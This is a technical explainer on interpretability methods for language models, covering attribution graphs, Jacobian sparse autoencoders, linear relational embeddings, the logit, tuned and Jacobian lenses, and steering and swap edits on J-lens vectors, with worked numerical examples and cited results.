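The absolute values prevent opposing chains from cancelling, so an important feature isn't pruned just because another offsets it. But they also remove the direction of the effect, so the scores would be the same if the feature raised the output by 3 instead of lowering it. A researcher has to check the signed edges to find the direction. With the default settings, pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.

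### Testing the graphs by intervention

On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and from there to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by reversing the sign of a group of features in the original model. Reversing a word's features suppressed the features for its initial.

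For the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph separates a path for the last digit from paths for the approximate size of the answer. Reversing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98 and left the size path mostly intact. 9 + 9 also ends in 8, which suggests that the model had started using the 9 twice. But then reversing the features for the final 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, and the model answered 91.

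These tests support the broad structure of the graphs more than the exact numbers. Ameisen and colleagues chose the range of layers with the largest effect on the answer for each acronym intervention, which makes an effect easier to find. Reversing a feature is also a larger change than removing it.

They also found that, across pairs of features, the influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablating the earlier feature. When they applied the same change to the original model and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 has a normalised squared error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ even with the best possible length, so most of the error one layer later is probably in the direction of the predicted effect.

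The errors compounded over later layers, and the predicted sizes became far less reliable than the predicted directions. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the frozen normalisation divisors, which can't adjust when a change makes the residual stream vector longer or shorter.

The cross-layer transcoder can also reduce the number of steps in the graph. On a prompt asking which country Copenhagen is in, single-layer transcoders showed a path through seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model builds up the concept in steps, the graph leaves out part of how the model works.

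Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later replicated and extended the method in a collaboration between Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. Some of the method's original developers took part, so the replication wasn't fully independent.

### Explaining where attention goes

With attention frozen, a graph can show that a head moved information from one word to another, but not why it attended there. In the acronym graph, "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it matters mainly by directing attention to the right words. They can't check this with their interventions, which also hold the attention weights at their original values.

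They propose explaining attention separately by studying how queries match keys, as Elhage and colleagues did in small models. The score between two positions is a product of two vectors, so it splits into parts. If $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ are the feature vectors that add up to the normalised state at the receiving position, and $g_1, g_2, \ldots$ those at the earlier position, the score is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{i,j} f_i^\top Q^\top K g_j,$$

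where $Q$ and $K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. Each term belongs to one pair of features. For the induction head that finds "Lee" after the second "Mrs", we would expect a large term that pairs "this token is Mrs" at the receiving position with "the previous token was Mrs" at "Lee".

This breakdown is exact even if the softmax is saturated, because it describes the score before the softmax. It doesn't fully explain the attention weight, though, because the softmax compares scores across positions. A pair that adds 2 to every position's score, for example, has no effect on where the head attends. Explaining the weight requires showing why "Lee" scored higher than the alternatives. The softmax correction in AtP\* estimates how a different query or key would change the output, but doesn't identify the features that made the original query and key match.

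### Training features for a sparse Jacobian

Attribution graphs need heavy pruning partly because so many features are connected. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find features with fewer connections in the first place. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the input to an MLP and another on its output, and added a penalty on the Jacobian between the two sets of features:

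$$\text{loss} = \text{error}_{\text{in}} + \text{error}_{\text{out}} + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|.$$

The error terms measure how well each autoencoder reconstructs its activations. $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of output feature $i$ with respect to input feature $j$, $k$ is the number of features active at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising absolute values pushes many entries towards zero, so each output feature depends on only a few input features. The training keeps each feature's vector at unit length. Without this constraint, training could reduce the penalty by rescaling features instead of removing connections.

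With 32,000 features on each side, the full matrix would have about a billion entries for each token. But only 32 features are active on each side, so at most 1,024 entries can be nonzero. Farnik and colleagues derived a formula that computes these entries with three matrix multiplications instead of repeated backward passes. Training a pair of autoencoders took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for an ordinary single one, so the penalty added little to the time needed to train two.

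In Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries. At moderate values of $\lambda$, the features reconstructed the activations almost as well as those of ordinary sparse autoencoders and scored about the same on automated interpretability tests. At high values of $\lambda$, quality dropped, almost entirely in the output autoencoder.

As a control, Farnik and colleagues repeated the training on models whose weights they had reset to random values. The Jacobians were much less sparse in these models, and the penalty improved sparsity by less, which suggests that the method picks up structure that the model learned. The control is valuable because automated interpretability scores can be about as high for random models as for trained ones, as earlier work cited by Farnik and colleagues found with ordinary sparse autoencoders.

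An input feature might still have a large effect on an output feature when the derivative between them is near zero. To check, Farnik and colleagues lowered one input feature by 1 (the typical activation was about 2.5) and measured the change in one output feature. The Jacobian predicted the size of the change almost exactly in 97.7% of pairs. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, the relationship was linear in 88% and linear above a threshold in another 10%. Most of the failed predictions involved output features close to their threshold, where the derivative was near zero but the intervention switched the feature off.

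These predictions are much more accurate than the earlier ones for whole layers and models, but the test is easier because it changes one feature at a time and measures the effect across a single MLP, with no attention involved. Since the penalty pushes most entries towards zero, many of the correct predictions may also be that almost nothing will happen. The method has so far worked only on the older MLP design used in GPT-2 and Pythia, although Farnik and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to extend to the gated MLPs in most recent models.

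## Can one linear map stand for a relation across many inputs?

A single linear map can stand for some relations across many inputs. Researchers can use only eight examples to build a map that takes a model's internal state for "France" to a prediction of "Paris" and also works for most other countries. The same method fails almost completely for some other relations, such as the one between companies and their chief executives, even when the model answers correctly. Later studies suggest that the successful maps may describe the subject, or a broad type of answer, more than the relation itself.

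### Building the map

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. One example is the relation between musicians and their instruments. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", the subject is "Miles Davis", and the model should continue with the object, "trumpet". The source $s$ is the state at the subject's last token in a middle layer. The target is the final-layer state at "the", from which the model predicts the object's first token. With the rest of the prompt fixed, the target is a function $F(s)$.

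Hernandez and colleagues compute the Jacobian $J_i$ of this function at $n=8$ subjects $s_i$. Each prompt begins with the other seven subject–object pairs, so that the model knows what kind of answer to give. They then average the Jacobians and the intercepts:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[F(s_i) - J_is_i\right].$$

The map for the relation, which they call a linear relational embedding, is

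$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta Ws + b,$$

where $\beta$ is a scaling factor. With one example and $\beta=1$, this is the usual linear approximation, $F(s_1) + J_1(s-s_1)$. The intercept is needed because a Jacobian multiplied by its input generally doesn't reproduce the output. Applying the unembedding to the result gives a predicted word.

The average is a good estimate if $F$ is one linear map plus deviations whose values and slopes average to zero over subjects.

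### Why the map needs a scaling factor

Differences between the local slopes don't cancel out, so a linear map can underestimate how much the output changes from one subject to another. Hernandez and colleagues compared the predicted change between pairs of subjects with the true change, which they calculated by adding up the Jacobians along the line between the subjects' states. The true change was about 2.5 times the prediction for athletes and their sports, and 4.2 times for countries and their capitals.

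Hernandez and colleagues point to layer normalisation, which prevents a change in a vector's length from producing a proportional change in the output. Saturation could also explain the gap. The sigmoid in the earlier softmax example is as flat at −5 as it is at 5, so averaging the slopes at these two points gives only a fifteenth of the average slope between them. Averaging over more subjects doesn't help if they all lie on flat stretches. The stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found would have this effect, although Hernandez and colleagues didn't test for them.

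An underestimated slope can change the predicted word because the intercept is the same for every subject. If the intercept adds 2 points more to "trumpet" than to "guitar", and the term $Ws$ for a guitarist adds 1 point more to "guitar" than to "trumpet", the map predicts "trumpet". Multiplying $Ws$ by 2.25 increases that 1 point to 2.25, so the map correctly predicts "guitar".

Hernandez and colleagues used $\beta=2.25$ for every relation in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Averaged over relations, the map agreed with the model on 59% of subjects at this value, compared with 43% at $\beta=1$. They chose 2.25 by trying a range of values rather than predicting it from the measured gaps. Because $\beta$ only scales the Jacobian, it can't correct errors in the Jacobian's direction.

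### How often the map gives the model's answer

The tests covered 47 relations and more than 10,000 subject–object pairs, including facts, common sense, word forms and social biases. The main results are for GPT-J, with further tests on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. Hernandez and colleagues kept only the pairs the model got right, and repeated each test with 24 different sets of examples.

They used two measures. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map and the full model have the same top token. Causality is the share of attempts in which an edit computed from the map makes the model answer with a chosen object. The table gives some of the results for GPT-J.

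| Subject and object | Distinct objects | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and its comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Country and largest city | 24 | 92% | 99% |
| Country and capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete and sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Musician and instrument | 6 | 59% | 76% |
| City and country | 21 | 44% | 89% |
| Star and constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% |
| Person and mother | 962 | 14% | 39% |
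| Person and father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company and CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

Faithfulness exceeded 60% for 22 of the 46 relations with listed scores. The relations that failed worst mostly involved names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at one layer.

A score above 60% means different things for different relations. One of the 22 has only two possible answers, so a faithfulness of 68% isn't far above guessing. Another links people to their universities, many of which have names that begin with "University". Both measures check only the first token of the answer, so the map can match the model without distinguishing one university from another.

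How well the map works also depends on the source layer. For athletes and their sports, it worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that later layers discard facts about the subject to make room for the next-word prediction. A simpler explanation, based on the path sum, is that attention has already carried the information to the last position by then, so changing the subject's state has little effect. When they removed the words between subject and object, so that the source and target were at the same position, the map worked well from late layers too, which fits both explanations.

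The maps can also recover answers that the model doesn't give. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that repeat a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then ask for the capital again. GPT-J gave the true answer only 2% of the time. Applying the relation's map to the state at the subject's last mention (here, "England") ranked the true answer first in 54% of 11,891 such prompts. They call this use of the map an attribute lens.

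### Comparison with fitted maps

A linear map can also be fitted directly to pairs of source and target states. Hernandez and colleagues did this with linear regression on the same eight examples, and the resulting map did worse than the Jacobian map for every type of relation. The comparison is fair for eight examples, but it doesn't show whether the Jacobian gives the best linear map. Eight pairs determine the regression in at most eight directions, while each Jacobian describes the response to a change in any direction.

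With more data, fitting a linear map works better than taking it from the Jacobian. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on thousands of sentences to match a model's probabilities for answers about each sentence's language, tense, subjectivity or truthfulness. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the Jacobian maps came close to the probes only on truthfulness. They were also slower, taking about 30 minutes for one layer, while testing the probe at all layers took about 40 minutes.

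The fitted probes show that the states contain more linear information than the Jacobian maps extract, but they don't show that the model uses it. The two methods also needed different prompts. With the prompts used for the Jacobian maps, the models sometimes kept giving the same few answers, so part of the gap between the methods may come from the prompts' wording.

### Running the map backwards

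To change "trumpet" to "guitar", Hernandez and colleagues take the final states for Miles Davis, $o$, and for the guitarist Cat Stevens, $o'$. They then compute the change to the subject's vector that should turn one into the other:

$$\Delta s = W^\dagger(o'-o).$$

In one example, after $\Delta s$ was added to the state for Miles Davis, the model wrote that he plays the "guitar live with his band".

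The matrix $W^\dagger$ is a low-rank inverse, which uses only the largest singular values of $W$. A full inverse would also divide by the small ones. Suppose $W$ multiplies one direction by 2 and another by 0.01, and the desired change in output is $(2, 0.1)$. The full inverse gives $(1, 10)$, so most of the edit goes along a direction that barely affects the output. Keeping only the largest singular value gives $(1, 0)$. For GPT-J, the best ranks were between 17 and 243, out of 4,096 dimensions.

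The edits succeeded 81% of the time on average. On selected relations, they did about as well as replacing the whole state with the one for Cat Stevens, which serves as an upper limit. Inserting the final state $o'$ at the subject's position behaved differently, so the edit doesn't just write the answer there. Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and rank that worked best for each relation, which probably raises the average somewhat.

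The edit is an easier test than faithfulness because it starts from a final state that already encodes the chosen answer. The map is only used to find a change that leads to that state, not to determine which answer belongs to the subject. This may be why the relation between cities and their countries scored 89% on causality but only 44% on faithfulness.

The success rate of the edits supports their predicted direction more than their predicted size. If the true slope is $\beta W$, the change should be $W^\dagger(o'-o)/\beta$. Hernandez and colleagues found that they had to skip dividing by $\beta$, which made the edit 2.25 times longer than the scaled map implies. The longer edit may compensate for the directions that the low-rank inverse drops, or it may push the state well into another stable region.

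### Why some relations work better than others

How often a relation's subjects and objects appear together in the training data is probably one factor in whether a linear map can stand for the relation. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted these co-occurrences for 25 factual relations in the training text of OLMo models. The counts had a correlation of 0.82 with causality. In the 7-billion-parameter model, average causality rose above 90% once a relation's pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times, whether that happened early or late in training. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo model.

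Merullo and colleagues also found that examples the model answers wrongly work as well for building the map as examples it answers correctly. This suggests that the Jacobian doesn't depend on the model recalling a particular fact.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tried to predict faithfulness without using the relation. They averaged Jacobians for the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for", using other subjects of the same type. They applied this averaged matrix to a subject's state, decoded the result, and recorded how highly the model's answer to the relation prompt ranked. In OLMo-3-7B, this score had a rank correlation of 0.77 with faithfulness across 28 relations. They conclude that a relation is linear to the extent that the model readily associates the subject with its answer.

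The evidence is weaker in the six other models tested, where the correlation ranged from 0.42 to 0.69. In GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, applying the unembedding directly to the subject's state, without a Jacobian, predicted faithfulness better. The number of possible answers also matters. Maps for people's parents did worse than the score predicted, and maps for the gender of a name did better because there are only two possible answers.

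Some failures start with how the model interprets the subject. For a star called "rho01 Cnc", the neutral-prompt readout gave "machining" and "CNC", the abbreviation for computer-controlled machine tools. If the model mistakes the star for a machine tool, a poor score is weak evidence about how it represents constellations.

### Relation or property

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country. They applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. A map specific to one relation should fail on the others, but many transferred. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree or a personality trait all scored around 65% on one another's subjects, and the occupation map scored higher on traits than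 the trait map did. Maps that give countries also transferred between different types of subject, while maps with no property in common scored zero.

The gender results alone are weak support, because always giving the more common of two answers scores at least 50%. The country results are more convincing because there are many possible answers. Some transfer is an artefact of checking only the first token. For example, the map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

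A more serious limitation is that Christ and colleagues trained their maps on the correct objects instead of computing them from Jacobians, and the Jacobian maps could behave differently.

Rohweder and colleagues tested Jacobian maps by combining the intercept from one relation with the subject term $\beta Ws$ from another relation that has the same subjects. For example, they paired the intercept for capitals with the subject term for largest cities, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The table shows how many correct answers each combination gave.

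| Intercept | Subjects | Own subject term | Other relation's subject term | Neutral-prompt subject term | No subject term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position in sport | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The intercept for capitals produced as many capitals with the largest-city term as with its own, but none without a subject term. The intercept therefore seems to set the kind of answer, while the averaged Jacobian mostly supplies information about the subject. The neutral-prompt term worked nearly as well for athletes but clearly worse for countries, so the Jacobian depends somewhat on the relation. The samples are small and cover two pairs of relations, and even the intact maps produced correct answers for only 12 of the 22 countries. The Jacobian lens has no intercept, and it averages over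 general text instead of examples of one relation.

Relations between forms of a word may work differently. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that in GPT-J and Llama-7B, the mean Jacobian without an intercept does nearly as well as the full map on these relations. The matrix must therefore encode most of each relation. Rohweder and colleagues excluded relations between words, so the two results don't conflict.

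If a map mainly supplies an answer of the right kind, it could also supply one for a subject that doesn't exist. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about invented entities, such as which constellation contains a star called "Bolo-03459". The models made up answers more often for relations that a linear map described well, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84 across 15 relations. Lu and colleagues used fitted maps rather than Jacobians. They also didn't intervene on the models, so their results don't show that the linear structure causes the made-up answers. Relations with a few common answers may be easier both to fit and to guess, and their controls weaken this explanation but don't rule it out.

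## How does an averaged Jacobian turn an internal state into words?

Multiplying an internal state by an averaged Jacobian gives a vector in the last layer's coordinates, and the unembedding turns that vector into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the state. This method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the first readout of this kind, the logit lens, in 2020. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding directly to a state $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer:

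$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that this amounts to setting the updates of all remaining layers to zero. The skip connections make that reasonable near the end of the model, where few updates remain. Earlier in the model, different layers may represent the same information in different directions, and the updates they add may be far from zero on average.

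The logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. At most layers, its average distribution over tokens differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits.

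Their remedy, the tuned lens, first applies a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)).$$

Training starts from $A_\ell = I$ and adjusts both terms to minimize the KL divergence between the readout and the model's final prediction. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. The tuned lens predicts the model's output much better than the logit lens does, and with much less bias towards particular tokens.

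### Inserting the averaged Jacobian

The J-lens also multiplies the state by a matrix, but takes the matrix from derivatives instead of training it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the definition is

$$J_\ell = \underset{x,\;t\le t'}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}, \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

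Here $L$ is the last layer, and the average runs over texts $x$, source positions $t$, and target positions $t'$ at or after the source. Each layer has one matrix, which stays the same for every new prompt. Setting $J_\ell = I$ gives the logit lens.

The matrix from the first two-dimensional example can show the difference. Suppose that it is an averaged Jacobian, and that the vocabulary contains only "spider" and "web", with unembedding vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. For the state $(1,2)$, the logit lens scores are 1 for "spider" and 2 for "web", before normalisation. Multiplying by the Jacobian gives

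$$\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\4&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}7\\6\end{pmatrix},$$

so the J-lens puts "spider" first.

*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens gives words such as "been", "not" and "a" in the lower layers shown, then "spider" and "legs" after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, followed by body parts such as "legs" and "claws". This is a single prompt picked as an illustration, but it shows the kind of content that interests users of the J-lens. "Spiders" would be an odd next word after "has", but the model plausibly needs the concept to produce "eight".

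### Computing the matrix

Gurnee and colleagues use 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to pretraining data. For each sequence, they run one backward pass per output coordinate, placing a 1 on that coordinate at every target position. At each source position, the pass for coordinate $i$ returns row $i$ of the Jacobian, summed over all the targets that the source can affect. They average each row over the source positions, then average the resulting matrices over all 1,000 sequences.

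The same backward passes supply the matrices for all layers. With $d = 4{,}096$, the procedure takes about 4.1 million backward passes. Batching reduces the running time, and the walkthrough *Anthropic's J-Lens* describes handling eight output coordinates at once. The J-lens needs little text. Its 1,000 sequences contain 128,000 tokens, while Belrose and colleagues trained their tuned lenses on up to about 66 million tokens.

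Implementation mistakes can be hard to notice. The documentation of *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four failed attempts caused by misread conventions. One such convention is that "layer $\ell$" means the state leaving block $\ell$, not the state entering it. Every wrong version gave plausible numbers, and only a comparison with a published lens revealed the errors. *J-Lens*, a replication attempt on GPT-2, includes two checks. With $J$ set to the identity, the code's output matched the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives agreed with the effects of small changes to the running network to within one part in a million.

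### Sums, averages and normalisation

The procedure sums over targets, although the definition calls for an average. Take a sequence of two tokens, which has three source–target pairs with Jacobians $J_{11}$, $J_{12}$ and $J_{22}$, where the first index is the source. The backward passes give $J_{11}+J_{12}$ at the first position and $J_{22}$ at the second. Averaging over the two positions gives

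$$\tfrac12(J_{11}+J_{12}+J_{22}),$$

while the mean over the three pairs has a third in place of the half. For $T$ tokens, the procedure's matrix is $(T+1)/2$ times the mean over pairs, which is 64.5 times for 128 tokens.

The factor has no effect on the readout because the final normalisation divides it out. In the two-token example, normalising $(7,6)$ gives about $(1.07, 0.92)$, and the softmax gives "spider" a probability of 54%. Multiplying $(7,6)$ by 64.5 before normalising gives the same result. Without normalisation, "spider" would get 73% from the smaller matrix and almost 100% from the larger one.

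This argument holds only if every pair has the same weight. If we averaged over each source's targets first and then over sources, the weights in the two-token sequence would be ¼, ¼ and ½. Those weights would give a different matrix, and normalisation can't undo the difference.

Weighting all pairs equally also favours short distances, because a sequence contains more pairs that are close together. In 128 tokens, 128 pairs have the source and target at the same position, but only one pair is 127 tokens apart. Half of all pairs are at most 37 tokens apart. In their theory, Ostrow and colleagues use a slightly different definition that excludes pairs at the same position and gives equal weight to each distance up to a fixed limit.

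The normalisation step also contains a learned gain, a diagonal matrix $\Gamma$ that rescales each coordinate. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the resulting score of token $w$, with unembedding vector $u_w$, in a form equivalent to

$$\frac{u_w^\top\,\Gamma\,J_\ell h_\ell}{r(J_\ell h_\ell)},$$

where $r$ is the root mean square. The divisor is the same for every token, so it affects how concentrated the probabilities are but not the ranking. The gain can change the ranking. If it shrank the first coordinate by a fifth in the example, the scores would be in proportion to 5.6 and 6, and "web" would come first.

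### Multiplying the state without an intercept

The J-lens multiplies the state by the averaged Jacobian but, unlike the relation maps, adds no intercept. The result is therefore not an estimate of the model's final state, even though Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as replacing all later layers with one matrix. In their tests, the J-lens matched the model's next-token distribution less closely than the tuned lens did at every depth, and less closely than the logit lens did through most of the network.

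If we add a small push $\varepsilon h$ to the states of many unrelated texts, their final states change by $\varepsilon Jh$ on average. If we ignore the final gain and normalisation, the top tokens in the J-lens are therefore those whose scores this push would raise most on average.

An intercept would improve the predictions, but it is the same for every state, so it contains no information about the state being studied. Gurnee and colleagues found an extreme case in the tuned lens. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the lens's learned matrix was effectively the identity, and nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$. Its better predictions in those layers were close to a fixed guess that ignored the input.

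States still have a common component after the intercept is dropped. If $\mu$ is the average state at a layer, then $Jh = J\mu + J(h-\mu)$, and the first term is the same in every readout at that layer. A token whose score $J\mu$ raises can rank highly on many prompts while providing little information about any of them. Comparing a readout with readouts from unrelated texts would reveal such tokens.

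### Why a derivative differs from a fitted slope

Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens correlational and their own lens causal. A model with three numbers shows what this means. Let $h$ be a feature at the current position and $c$ a feature at an earlier position, which a later attention head will bring over. The output is

$$y = h + 2c.$$

The two features tend to occur in the same texts, so that across texts

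$$c = 0.8h + \text{noise},$$

where the noise averages zero and is unrelated to $h$. If we raise $h$ by 1 inside the model, $c$ stays as it was and $y$ rises by 1. The derivative is therefore 1. But a line fitted to recorded values of $h$ and $y$ has a slope of $1 + 2\times0.8 = 2.6$, because texts in which $h$ is higher by 1 also have a $c$ that is higher by 0.8 on average.

The fitted slope is better for prediction. If $h$ and $c$ both have mean 0 and variance 1, its mean squared error is 1.44, compared with 4 for the derivative. But it overstates the effect of intervening on $h$ by a factor of 2.6.

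The example depends on where $c$ comes from. If later layers computed $c$ from $h$, raising $h$ would also raise $c$, and the derivative would also be 2.6, since a Jacobian sums over all paths. If $c$ were part of the same state vector as $h$, a fit to both features would recover the correct slopes, 1 and 2. The tuned lens can't correct for information held at other positions in this way because it uses the vector at only one position.

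Training rewards the tuned lens for using any regularity that helps it predict the model's final output. On a prompt that the model answers with "red" by way of "Mars", the tuned lens gave "red" in every layer from 38% of the way through the model. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens can predict early what kind of token the answer will be, and then gives the likeliest token of that kind at every layer.

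The difference between correlation and causation can't be the whole explanation. A path that computes "red" from "Mars" is causal, so it contributes to the Jacobian on this prompt. Averaging over general text must dilute that contribution, since predicting such text rarely requires the colour of a planet. The tuned lens also reflects more than correlation. Belrose and colleagues found that the directions with the most influence on its readout also tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output.

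### J-lens vectors

The matrix $W_UJ_\ell$ has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues call these rows J-lens vectors. The one for token $w$ is

$$v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w,$$

which is the average gradient of the token's score, before the final normalisation. As with any product of this form, computing it takes only one backward pass per text. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* contains vectors of the form $J^\top v$ for 32 fixed directions at each training checkpoint, and full matrices only for the final model.

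J-lens vectors can overlap much more than the unembedding vectors they come from. In the spider example, the unembedding vectors are perpendicular, but the J-lens vectors are $(3,2)$ and $(4,1)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.94. They overlap because the matrix's singular values, 5.40 and 0.93, are unequal. Ostrow and colleagues show that every J-lens vector is a mixture of the matrix's right singular vectors, with more weight on those with large singular values. The J-lens vectors therefore cluster around the few directions that the matrix amplifies most. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens vectors lay mostly in a low-rank subspace and were almost perpendicular to the logit lens vectors for the same tokens.

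The inner product of a state with $v_w$ gives a score for one token, and researchers can use it as a detector for that concept without ranking the whole vocabulary. Because the vectors overlap, a high score doesn't mean that the state contains the concept. Suppose that in three dimensions "France" has the J-lens vector $(1, 0, 0)$ and "China" has $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and consider the state

$$h = 3\,v_{\text{France}} + 0.5\,v_{\text{China}} + (0,0,5) = (3.3,\ 0.4,\ 5).$$

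The scores are 3.3 for "France" and 2.3 for "China". "China" gets 1.8 of its 2.3 points from its overlap with "France".

### The J-space

Sparse decomposition corrects for this overlap by searching for a small set of J-lens vectors whose combination, with no negative coefficients, comes closest to the state. Gurnee and colleagues use gradient pursuit, an algorithm that adds the vector most aligned with the unexplained part of the state, adjusts the coefficients and repeats. In the example, it starts with "France", adds "China" and arrives at coefficients of 3 and 0.5, leaving the vector $(0,0,5)$ unexplained.

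Gurnee and colleagues limit the decomposition to $k$ J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. They define the J-space as the set of states that at most $k$ of these vectors can produce with nonnegative coefficients. Without the limit, the decomposition would be uninformative, because almost any state could be written exactly as a combination of J-lens vectors in many different ways. Vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, far more than the few thousand dimensions of a typical residual stream, so the vectors usually span the whole space.

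*J-Space* bases its choice of 25 J-lens vectors on measurements. It adds vectors until the next one improves the reconstruction less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this happens after a median of about 25 vectors.

The J-space is a union of cones, one for each choice of $k$ tokens. It isn't a vector space, because two states that each need 25 vectors can add up to a state that needs 50, which lies outside. A state's J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space. In the France example this is $(3.3, 0.4, 0)$, which has 31% of the state's squared length. In the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the component typically accounted for less than 10% of the variance.

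The paper's appendix gives a formal definition that doesn't quite match. It measures a state's distance from the J-space by projecting the state onto the span of $k$ vectors, which allows negative coefficients. The state $(1,2)$ from the spider example equals $1.4\,(3,2) - 0.8\,(4,1)$, so its distance is zero by this definition, even though it isn't in the cone of nonnegative combinations.

### Steering, ablation and swaps

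The same vectors can be used to change a state while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of one vector, $h + \alpha v_w$. Ablation removes the state's projection onto a vector. A swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts. It puts the two vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\ v_t]$ and finds the state's coordinates along them with the pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$, which corrects for overlap. It then writes the coordinates back in the opposite order:

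$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. For the France example, $c$ is $(3, 0.5)$ and $\sigma(c)$ is $(0.5, 3)$. The change is therefore $-2.5\,v_{\text{France}} + 2.5\,v_{\text{China}} = (-1, 2, 0)$.

| Operation | New state | Score for "France" | Score for "China" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3.3, 0.4, 5) | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Steer towards "China" with α = 2 | (4.5, 2, 5) | 4.5 | 4.3 |
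| Ablate "France" | (0, 0.4, 5) | 0 | 0.32 |
| Swap "France" and "China" | (2.3, 2.4, 5) | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Steering towards "China" also raises the score for "France", which stays ahead. Ablating "France" removes most of the score for "China". Only the swap reverses the order. None of the operations changes the third coordinate. If we had exchanged the scores instead of the coordinates, by subtracting $v_{\text{France}}$ once and adding $v_{\text{China}}$ once, "France" would still be ahead, 2.9 to 2.7.

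The scores trade places exactly only because both vectors have length 1. J-lens vectors can differ in length, and then the scores won't swap exactly. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes multiply the change by a factor to make the swap stronger. Doubling the change in the example would give scores of 1.3 and 4.3.

Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude normally answers 8. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in Claude's internal state, it answered 6, although neither animal is named in the prompt. The lens is defined in terms of infinitesimal changes, so its definition doesn't guarantee that an edit this large will work.

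### Design choices

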